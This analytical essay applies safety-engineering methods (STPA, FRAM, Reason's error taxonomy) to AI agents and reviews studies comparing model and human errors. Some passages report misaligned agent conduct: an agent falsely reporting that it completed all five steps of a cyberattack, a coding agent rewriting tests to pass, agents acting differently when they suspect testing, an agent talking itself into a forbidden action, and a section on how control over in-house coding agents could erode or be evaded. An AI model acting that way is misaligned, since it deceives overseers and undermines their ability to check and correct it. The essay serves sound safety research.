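Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, then applied both Broken Nodes and Broken Links to an aircraft of this kind. They sorted the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. (Enfeeblement usually means that people lose abilities they have handed over to machines.) They think existing defence design processes can handle most of the performance risks, but that the other categories need new controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system of people and organisations around it.

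Salmon and colleagues also state that conventional safety management has never encountered two of the five categories, goal alignment and super-intelligence. If they are right, even a perfect archive of aviation incidents would contain no examples for testing predictions in those categories. The agent incidents of 2026 may include the first possible examples.

The claim is easier to accept for super-intelligence than for goal alignment. Safety managers have long dealt with crews and companies that pursued one goal, such as keeping to a schedule, at the expense of others. The same behavior in a machine might be harder to notice or correct, but some of that experience would probably still apply. If so, human records might offer at least partial criterion data for goal alignment.

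### Whether to wait for records

The researchers analyse imaginary systems mainly because they think waiting for real ones would be too late. McLean and colleagues point out that road authorities were slow to respond to the risks of mobile phones and autonomous vehicles. They also expect governments to adopt an AGI traffic manager quickly if one becomes available, because road crashes kill about 1.35 million people a year worldwide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that controls developed only after an AGI exists would come too late.

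This argument is a good one when applied to failures that would remove the means of correcting them. If MILTON permanently escaped its controllers' authority, that would add one failure to the record, but nobody could use the information, so it makes no sense to require analysts to see such a failure before they prepare for it.

But only 21 of MILTON's 363 risks concern its removal from human control, and at most three more concern self-preservation. When a missing traffic report causes a jam, someone can record the failure and fix it. Waiting for evidence of risks like that would be harmful but not fatal, and today's control centres could already supply some of that evidence.

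The argument also gives a reason to act on an unverified prediction, but it does not make the prediction more likely to be true. A government that can fund ten new controls still has to choose among 363 risks, and it cannot determine which to address first from the list or from the urgency of the problem.

Human factors researchers disagree about the premise as well. In 2023 ten of them, including six who worked on MILTON, separately wrote down what they saw as the main risks of AGI. Nancy Cooke, who studies teams of people and machines, did not believe AGI is possible. She thought that if it did arrive, its risks would be no different from those of guns, planes or social media. The roboticist Missy Cummings was more worried about people who believe AGI is already here, and compared them to Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car seems able to drive itself. Catherine Burns,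 who works on healthcare systems, thought the danger came from people, because an AGI would learn their hatred and biases.

Six of the ten experts named threats to humanity's existence. Five of those six had worked on MILTON, and the sixth, Peter Hancock, was the only one of the four outsiders to give that answer. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but agreement within the MILTON team is not the same as agreement in the field. Some of the dissenters' predictions are also easier to check. Cummings's concern is about products on sale now, so investigators can find out how often drivers trust them too much.

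### Methods that treat safety as control

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have another family of methods based on the idea that an accident can happen even if no part breaks. The System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) describes a system as controllers that give commands to a process and receive feedback from it. An accident becomes possible when the controllers no longer keep the process within safe limits.

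System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a related method of hazard analysis. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if a controller failed to give it, gave it when doing so was unsafe, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. Because STPA covers timing, an analyst using it can predict a late message, which an analyst using Broken Links cannot.

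*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help people who run systems containing AI carry out this last step. For each part of the control loop, including the controller's picture of the process, its sensors and any delays, the user asks how the characteristics of AI might make that part inadequate. The worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

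The framework has been worked out for a simple control loop and does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or systems without a single controller. MILTON learns continually and directs a fleet of other AI systems, so it would be outside that range. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AGI, and note that there can be no evidence on this yet. McLean and colleagues responded to the same lack of evidence by specifying an AGI in detail.

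### Coding agents inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting that already exists, in which AI companies let AI agents write and run code on the companies' own systems. These may include the systems that train and test later models. The paper defines loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

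They used public documents, mainly those of AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, to describe a generic company. They assumed that the company has reasonable safeguards: it logs what the agents do, restricts where they can run code, and ordinarily has a person review their code before it enters the codebase. They then used STPA and two other methods to look for what could still go wrong.

| Method | What the analyst looks for | One finding |
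|---|---|---|
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Gaps in the way published policies assign control | The documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can cut it back |
| STPA | Commands that could be unsafe | The safety team shuts an agent down only after it has produced harmful output |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Ways in which ordinary variation in people's work could weaken safeguards | Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and look for what it has led them to expect |

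Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps in the public documents, which do not identify who has the authority to pause or restrict the agents, or who reports incidents. They note that a company may well have given these jobs to someone without saying so. Any reader can check the documents for such gaps, but it takes inside information to tell whether the company itself has them.

The late shutdown in the STPA analysis can happen without a broken part or a malicious agent. The safety team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is acceptable, given how quickly agents act. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

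Their FRAM findings describe how control could decline slowly. Managers might grant a few exceptions to the rules on what agents may access, engineers might delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes might grow faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all reduce control, and they are likely to happen together because the same pressures cause them. Control could also decline suddenly if the company replaced the agent's model overnight, because its monitoring would still be set up for the old one.

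As the agents' own code and tests filled the codebase, reviewers and tools would increasingly check new code against a standard that the agents had helped to set. An agent's systematic mistakes might then come to look normal.

These analyses have some of the same weaknesses as the study of MILTON. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, but they did not measure how much the results would vary. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. FRAM assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

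They are more restrained about their results, however. They discarded two candidate patterns, one as unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and the other as ordinary software quality management. They also decline to rank the hazards or estimate their likelihood because, without data on how often failures occur, any numbers would give a false impression of precision.

These analyses could be tested, which is their main advantage over MILTON. They list the records that would help: the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time it takes to act on an alert, the number of code changes per reviewer, the quality of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Exceptions piling up while review quality fell over the same months would support the prediction of a gradual decline, and both staying steady while agents did more of the work would count against it.

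A company could test the prediction about explanations with the reviewers, code and agents it already has. It could plant the same faults in two sets of code changes, show the agent's explanation to only one group of reviewers, and compare how many faults each group found.

Outsiders can't check these predictions because the developers hold the data. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. Until something like that happens, the predictions can be checked only in principle. The company the researchers describe is also a composite, so an auditor would have to redraw the control structure for a real company before comparing the predictions with its records.

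### Probabilities from 272 experts

Carlucci and colleagues would not put probabilities on loss of control, partly because there has never been a catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' probabilities for AI risks more generally, based on a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

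The survey covered 24 categories of AI risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. For each category in which they had expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

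The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories, assuming organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" measures, both estimates fell to about 12%, but no category fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues note that these figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The headline of MIT's web summary of the survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is worded less carefully. It lists 18 risk domains that "carry" a probability of at least 10%, although the text below attributes this to the experts' judgement.

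The 95% interval around the highest figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, can also mislead, because it indicates only how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show whether such experts tend to be too worried or not worried enough.

The experts surveyed may be too worried. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. These estimates are not directly comparable with the survey's, because one of the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people. The survey also isn't fully independent of the AGI studies, because McLean and Salmon are among its authors,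 and many of its authors served on the panel.

Unlike the predictions about MILTON, these have a deadline. If 18 categories each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and the other six each have at least a 5% chance, the expected number of categories with a catastrophe is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1, even if the risks are correlated. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in any category would be at most 11%. Saeri and colleagues expect them to be correlated, which would make that outcome more likely, so five years without a catastrophe would be evidence against the panel's figures but would not refute them.

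Even then, the figures would be hard to check. They are conditional on nobody taking new measures, and some organisations and governments surely will. The categories overlap, so one AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Someone would also have to decide whether AI had caused a given $100 billion loss, which would be hard in categories such as inequality and unemployment.

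The categories are also much broader than failure modes. An expert who estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" has not said what the system would do wrong, so even if a catastrophe happened, nobody could tell from the estimate whether the expert had foreseen the failure that caused it.

The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic harm is. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power than about cybercrime. The experts could at least start from past cases when estimating cybercrime, but there are no historical rates for the other three.

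## What human error categories assume about the one who errs

Psychologists and engineers have been collecting and classifying human errors for decades. If AI agents err for the same reasons as people, analysts could borrow these categories, along with their explanations and remedies. But the categories describe people. In 1990 the psychologist James Reason defined an error as an occasion when "a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome" for reasons other than chance. Courses on medical safety such as the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* teach this definition. To apply it to a machine, an analyst has to say what the machine planned and intended.

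### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by intention. Slips and lapses occur when an action does not go as planned. A slip is a failure in carrying out the plan, and a lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake occurs when the action goes as planned but misses its goal because the plan was inadequate.

His examples come from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has made a lapse, but only if she forgot. If she believed the later time was correct, the late dose would be a mistake.

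Reason explains many slips by the limits of attention. When something else takes up a person's attention, their actions may follow a familiar routine instead of the plan. He puts these "strong habit intrusions" at about 40% of absent-minded slips. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He told the inquest he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker. Lapses often involve prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the intended time.

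A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, so calling an act a violation assumes that the person knew the rule and chose to break it. Reason notes that failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Reason built on the work of Jens Rasmussen. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), Rasmussen had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians found faults in electronic circuits. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels of behaviour.

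At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and carries it out smoothly without conscious control, as in handwriting. At the rule-based level, they recognise a familiar situation and follow a stored rule, which may come from experience or from someone else's instructions. They may never put the goal into words. At the knowledge-based level, no rule fits, so they have to state a goal, devise a plan and test it by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works.

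People find it hard to switch from following rules to reasoning. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators kept trying to work out which procedure applied. One of them later told Congress that nobody had written a procedure for what was happening.

Reason also divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. During a flu epidemic, a doctor who treats a feverish child for flu and misses meningitis makes a rule-based mistake by applying a good rule where it does not fit. A junior doctor who prescribes the usual dose to a kidney patient, not knowing that such patients need a different one, makes a knowledge-based mistake.

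An observer can't always tell the level of control from the action. The boundary between skill and rule depends on training and attention, so one operator may do by habit what another does by following a rule. Asking the operator only partly helps, because people can report the rules they followed but not how they controlled a skilled movement.

### What an agent has instead

The model in a language-model agent generates text, including commands that software tools carry out, and takes the results as input before generating more. Such a system has rough counterparts to some of what the human error categories assume.

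| Category | What it presupposes in a person | Nearest counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An intention, and attention that can stray from it | A plan written in the trace, which may or may not govern the next command |
| Lapse | An intention that the person can forget | An instruction that drops out of the text the model can process, or loses influence among other text |
| Rule-based mistake | A stored rule, and a way to recognise when it applies | Written instructions, and patterns learned in training |
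| Knowledge-based mistake | An explicit goal and a mental model | A stated goal and written reasoning; researchers dispute what lies behind them |
| Violation | Knowledge of a rule and a choice to break it | A rule in the instructions; the log may show no choice |

Memory is perhaps the closest match, though it fails differently in a model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and early instructions can drop out during a long task. Text still in the window does not fade with time. An instruction from an hour ago remains intact if little text has been added since, but the model may miss a more recent one if it arrives with a 300-page document.

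Attention in language models resembles human attention mainly in name. Most of these models use a calculation called attention to weight earlier pieces of text when they generate the next one. The weights add up to one, so, as with human attention, more on one passage means less on the others. But a model makes many of these calculations side by side, and none of them resembles a driver's mind wandering from the road.

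Intention is the hardest to establish. The pilots who turned the wrong knob could say which one they had meant to turn. An agent may write that it is going to delete the old folder, but the same model produces both that sentence and the command, and the sentence may not describe what led to the command. An agent's reports can also be false. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that carries out only the first and last steps of a five-step cyberattack and reports that it completed all five.

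### Visible form and cause

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, used terms from genetics to separate the visible form of an erroneous action, which he called the phenotype, from its cause, which he called the genotype. Bolton (2017) lists his phenotypes, which include starting an action too early or too late. SHERPA's error modes are also mostly visible forms.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) complain in *Behind Human Error* that incident databases typically describe only the phenotype, the visible form of an error, in the vocabulary of one industry, so analysts get lost in the details and miss the patterns. One such pattern is mode error, in which an operator does something that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. After an airliner crashed at Strasbourg, people in the industry pointed to earlier incidents with similar mode errors that had ended less badly.

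Mode error is a cause of sorts, but it depends less on the operator's psychology than "slip" does. An AI agent that runs a command on a company's live system instead of the intended test copy makes a very similar error, whatever goes on inside the model.

### An agent deletes the wrong folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last year's reports, and it deletes the folder "reports-2026" instead of "reports-2025". Anyone with the request and the log can classify this as "right operation on wrong object", one of SHERPA's action modes. This classification requires a standard, in this case the user's request, but no assumptions about a mind.

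Calling the deletion of the wrong folder a "slip" also assumes that the agent had planned to delete the right one. The same folder could be missing for several other reasons.

| What happened before the deletion | Human category | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote that it would delete "reports-2025", then issued a command to delete "reports-2026" | Slip | Compare each command with the written plan before it runs |
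| The user had named the folder early in a long session, and that message had dropped out of the context window | Lapse | Repeat the user's message before any deletion |
| The agent assumed that the folder nobody had changed for longest was last year's | Rule-based mistake | Make the agent check the dates inside the files |
| The agent noted a rule against deleting "reports-2026" and deleted it anyway to free disk space | Violation | Withdraw its permission to delete that folder |
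| "reports-2025" was a shortcut that led to "reports-2026" | None, because the tool was misleading | Make the tool show where shortcuts lead |

Even the first row is uncertain, since "slip" fits only if the agent was acting on the written plan. If the agent was supposed to delete one folder and archive the other but swapped them, Reason would call the error a reversal. He quotes a story from 1711 about a man who threw his watch into the Thames and put a pebble in his pocket. Reason attributes such errors to interference between two parts of a task. A log could show that the agent swapped the folders, but not that interference caused the swap.

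Categories based on an error's visible form therefore transfer to machines more easily than categories based on its cause. But most remedies depend on the cause. For example, repeating the user's message would not fix a misleading shortcut. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argues that organisations should remove the conditions that lead to unsafe acts instead of trying to prevent each act from recurring, because one condition, such as time pressure, can lead to many different acts. Similarly, a company that protected only "reports-2026" and left the underlying condition in place would probably lose another folder.

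Reason also accepts that some unsafe acts will happen whatever anyone does, so there must be defences between the act and the harm. If the company kept every deleted folder for 30 days, it could recover the reports in all five cases without knowing the cause.

Analysts can also look for causes without using psychological terms. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, sort machine failures by the system's output. They ask, for example, how much the output varies for the same input, how much a small change to the input affects it, and whether performance declines gradually at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. They ask about intention only when analysing people, for example whether the user is using the output as the designer intended. Their worked example is an invented air traffic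 control system, so it shows how to use the categories but not how well they predict failures.

An analyst could restore the deleted folder and run the same request 100 times. If the agent deleted the wrong folder in 30 runs, but in only two when the analyst repeated the user's message just before the deletion, losing the message was probably part of the cause. The analyst could conclude this without deciding whether to call the error a lapse.

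### The case for borrowing

Bellay and colleagues at the American research organisation Battelle argue that generative agents resemble human cognition "both by design and necessity", and that the models behind them learned from huge quantities of human text and images. They think some of safety engineers' long experience with critical systems that depend on independent, creative and fallible people should also apply to these agents.

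One proposal starts from the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error, and gives each a counterpart for AI agents. The counterpart of complacency is relying too much on what the model learned in training. For instance, an agent asked about a basketball player's team may name a former one even when more recent information is available. The counterpart of fatigue is being given a task that needs more context than the agent can process.

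Reason's account of human error also supports this. He thinks nearly all errors happen when something needed for the correct action, such as attention or knowledge, is missing and the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This also roughly describes a language model, which learns to produce likely continuations of text. The bus driver's route and the basketball player's former team are both answers that had usually been right.

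Some of the matches in the dirty dozen are loose, however. Bellay and colleagues match lack of assertiveness in their table with output that is not relevant enough for whoever has to interpret it, but in their text with an agent that loses track of one of its instructions. They match pressure with an agent that puts speed before accuracy in one place and with an agent that falsely reports success in the other. If the same human cause can be matched with two unrelated machine failures, naming it doesn't explain either of them.

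The remedies also differ. A tired pilot needs rest, but for a "fatigued" agent Bellay and colleagues suggest passing data-heavy subtasks to other agents. That suggestion is based on how context windows work, not on anything known about tiredness. The list of twelve causes is useful for finding weaknesses but much less useful for diagnosing errors. Their short paper proposes a line of research and does not test whether the causes predict agents' errors.

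The argument from human training data also has a weakness, because a model can reproduce a human error without sharing its cause. Reason describes a game in which someone answers a series of questions with "oak", "croak", "cloak" and so on, and is then asked what the white of an egg is called. Most people say "yolk", partly because the earlier rhymes have primed them. If a language model gave the same answer, it might be reproducing an account of the game from its training data.

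Human text may also record some errors better than others. People write down their false beliefs and bad rules at length, usually without knowing they are wrong, but they seldom record slips such as putting the milk in the cupboard. Models may therefore pick up more human mistakes than human slips, although this is a conjecture.

### Failures without a close human counterpart

Bellay and colleagues themselves point to differences between agents and people. A small change in wording can greatly change what an agent does. Agents also read their own output, so an agent may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually accept a version of it. People talk themselves into things too, but a slight rewording doesn't usually change what they do.

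Many copies of one model can share a flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 human administrators independently has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong folder after a software update. On average ten will do so, and the number will almost never exceed 25. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model share a flaw that the update has a 1% chance of triggering. The average is still ten deletions, but 99 times out of 100 nothing happens, and the other time all 1,000 copies delete the wrong folder. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they work on different files and their output is partly random.

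Different people can make the same error when they face the same hazard. British studies found that a large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal occurred at relatively few signals, which suggests that the problem was those signals and not careless drivers. A railway can move a badly placed signal. But when copies of an AI model share a flaw, the common element is the operator, and the flaw is present wherever the model is used. Forty-six runs of one model are therefore not equivalent to the 46 pilots in the flight deck study, because the runs provide little evidence about how a different model would behave.

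Exploiting a scoring rule fits Reason's scheme awkwardly. A coding agent that earns its score when a program passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. If its goal was the score, its actions went as planned and achieved the goal, so it made no slip, lapse or mistake. It committed a violation only if it had a rule against changing the tests. The designer's plan did fail, because the tests were meant to measure whether the program worked. Reason would class this as a latent failure, a decision whose harmful effects stay hidden until something else brings them out. That category fits well because it describes the human designer. People also game their targets, so the behaviour is not entirely new.

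Agents may also behave differently when something suggests that they are being tested, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera. None of the human schemes has a category for this, because it is not an error, but it affects which errors an observer sees.

### Error as a judgement made afterwards

Some safety researchers object to the label "human error". Sidney Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*, regards human error as a symptom of failure and a place to start investigating, not as a cause. Woods and colleagues call human error a judgement made in hindsight. Citing Hollnagel, they write that for investigators there is, in a real sense, no such thing as human error. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes a shift in the field from an "old view" of error to a "new view" of this kind.

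In one flight simulator study, researchers arranged a series of faults that would make the crew lose an engine if they managed their fuel in the standard way. One flight engineer learned that a fuel gauge was not working, chose a non-standard fuel arrangement as a precaution, and avoided all the later trouble. His choice was an error under the standard procedure, but he did better than the crews who followed it. If his arrangement had caused a different problem, investigators would probably have called the same decision a mistake.

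Counts of errors depend on such judgements too. Reason cites an analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants that identified 387 root causes and classed 52% of them as human performance problems. He says operators initiated only about 8% of the total. That 8% seems to be the group labelled "failure to follow procedures", which made up 16% of the human performance problems. "Lack of knowledge or training" made up another 18% of them. If Reason had counted those against the operators as well, their share would have more than doubled, to about 18% of the total.

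People and agents can still be compared despite this objection. Nobody needs hindsight to establish that the folder is gone and that the user asked to delete a different one. But any claim that the agent acted badly needs a stated standard, as Woods and colleagues insist, and a comparison of error rates needs the same standard for people and agents. If a company records an administrator's wrong deletion as "confusing folder names" and an agent's as "agent error", its figures will make the agent look worse even if the two are equally reliable.

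Woods and colleagues explain failures by the knowledge and attention a situation demands and the conflicting goals it involves, and they add in a footnote that the same scheme can be used to evaluate expert systems and mixed teams of people and machines. They also assume that, sabotage aside, people act reasonably given what they know and want. This assumption can't be applied to an AI agent without evidence, because the investigator may need to find out whether the agent was pursuing the user's goal.

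To keep hindsight out, they recommend asking similar practitioners what they would have done at each point, preferably without telling them how the incident ended. With an agent, investigators could go further if they have saved the files, the tools and the full text the model had read. They could restart it just before the deletion and see how often it chooses the same folder. They could also give the same material to human administrators and count how many delete the same folder.

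## Experiments on whether models err as people do

Suppose a person and a program label the same 100 photographs, and each gets 90 right. They may have missed the same ten, or the program may have missed ten that the person found easy. An analyst who had studied the person's errors could have predicted the program's errors only in the first case.

### Equal scores, different pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this overlap with Cohen's kappa, using "right" and "wrong" as the two labels, and called the result error consistency. In the example, two independent observers would be expected to both be right on 81 of the 100 pictures and both be wrong on one, so chance agreement is 0.82. If the person and the program miss the same ten pictures, kappa is 1. If they miss ten each but no pictures in common, they agree on 80, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1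 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

The data came from earlier experiments in which people saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Sixteen image classifiers, all convolutional neural networks, labelled the same pictures.

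On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, kappa between people averaged 0.331. It was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, did no better, with a kappa of 0.066 with people. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. On all three kinds of altered picture, networks agreed with one another more than people did.

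Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks very likely use different strategies. Matching errors would be weaker evidence of a shared strategy, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. The networks they tested are old and could only classify images.

A newer comparison, which tested reasoning, gives a more mixed result. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers had wrong answers from more than 1,700 people. They also gave 400 puzzles, ten times each, to two language models trained to reason at length, and ran one of them, GPT-OSS-120B,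 at three levels of effort.

The researchers looked for rules that could have produced a given wrong answer. They started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly, had a language model propose changes to a few lines, and kept only the altered programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

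The most common type of error for both people and models was using the right operation with the wrong feature. It made up 45% of the human errors that the researchers could reconstruct, and between 43% and 64% of the models'. Both also tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one or explained only some of the examples.

But people and models failed on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model set-up's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the set-ups themselves. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because three of the four set-ups were the same model at different levels of effort. An analyst who knew the human errors could therefore guess reasonably well how a model would go wrong on a puzzle, but only poorly which puzzles it would get wrong.

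The finding about types of error needs some caution. The search recovered a rule for about half of the human errors and 52% to 63% of the models'. Because it starts from the correct program and changes only a few lines, it will miss the stranger errors, and people and models may differ most in those. A language model also sorted the errors into types. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) shows how unreliable such sorting can be. On 32 Bengali and Chinese instances of two test items, a model applied the label "collapse" 27 times, while two rounds of human review applied it four and eight times.

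Conversely, people and a model can fail on the same item in different ways. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares picture naming by patients with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and by LLaVA, a model that processes images and text. The patients named "stethoscope" correctly only 16% of the time, and the model only 24%. The patients' most common error was to say something that is not a word, whereas the model usually gave a word with a related meaning.

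### When the content is believable

Many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, and people accept the argument because they believe the conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tested for this effect in people and language models on three kinds of logical problem. Like people, the models answered more accurately when the content supported the correct inference.

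Models now differ widely in how much worse they reason when logic and intuition conflict. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on arguments where the two agreed and arguments where they conflicted. Twelve did worse when they conflicted, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points.

| Model | Logic and intuition agree | Logic and intuition conflict |
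|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |

An analyst who predicted this error for "language models" in general would have been right about Llama and almost entirely wrong about Gemini.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested reasoning about everyday events rather than logic, giving 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a choice of two endings. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, the answer marked correct is "colder", but people and models often choose "warmer". People were right 71% of the time overall. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same scenario again, and defended them, so carelessness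 is not the main explanation.

Gemma-4-12b, which answered 61% of the questions correctly, matched the human answers best. Its results across 22 combinations of topic and question format correlated with people's at 0.89, though the match on single questions was weaker. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but resembled people less. If that holds more widely, human error categories would describe the models companies are replacing better than the ones they are adopting.

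Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for a cause of the models' resemblance to people. They found units inside the models that responded to particular content, such as Chicago or a painting, and others that responded to the abstract structure of the scenario. Disturbing the content units reduced the resemblance more than disturbing the structure units did. They take this as evidence that both people and models match patterns in everyday reasoning. However, the corresponding units in a person's brain can't be disturbed in the same way, so the only evidence about people is that their answers are similar to the models'.

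### Human biases that models lack or reverse

If an analyst predicted AI failures from the systematic biases that psychologists have found in human decisions, most of the predictions would be unreliable. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested six models for 16 bias effects that researchers had measured in a human sample. The model closest to people reproduced 11 of the effects, and the furthest reproduced five. The sunk cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it, ran in the opposite direction in five of the six models.

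The same models all avoided an error called probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time, the best strategy is to guess red every time, but many people guess red on about 70% of the trials. Every model chose the best option, compared with only 30% of people. If an analyst had predicted that the models would make this error because people do, the prediction would have counted as a false alarm in the terms of the flight deck study.

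Longer reasoning doesn't seem to remove the biases that remain. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models from four families with their non-reasoning counterparts on 30 items. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart. On average, though, the models moved away from the direction of the human bias, except in anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

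Even when a model's errors closely match people's, the cause may be unclear. In the Watanabe illusion, people see a slanted line inside a circle and pick which of 11 dots it would hit if it continued. The right answer is the top dot, but 131 people tended to pick one near the middle. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that five models erred in the same direction as people. The researchers examined the internal workings of one model. The correct answer was dominant in its middle layers, but later layers overwrote it when the question asked for a visual judgement.

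A better image encoder would probably not help a model that already has the right answer at an intermediate stage. Naming the illusion and asking for step-by-step visual reasoning didn't help either, and only telling the model the answer changed its responses. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of such effects, accordingly uses "cognitive bias" for behaviour that resembles a human bias and makes no claim about the process that produces it.

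### A prediction from the training objective

The experiments above took an error known in people and looked for it in models. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started instead from how language models are trained. Models learn to predict the next word, so they favour likely text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a model's accuracy would fall when the correct answer is an improbable string, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested this on tasks such as decoding ciphers and forming acronyms.

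Simple ciphers work well for these experiments. In a Caesar cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding "the dog ate it" takes the same steps, on the same letters, as decoding "it dog the ate". Anyone who follows the rule should do equally well on both, while a system that favors likely text should do worse on the second. The rule is also the same whether the shift is familiar, such as the 13 places in rot-13, or unusual.

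The models showed the predicted pattern. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the tests on o1, a model OpenAI trained specifically to reason. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same way. A later benchmark, *CipherBank* (2025), records frequent errors in decoding names under two of its ciphers. This would fit the prediction, because a name is usually harder to guess from context than an ordinary word, but the benchmark does not rule out other explanations.

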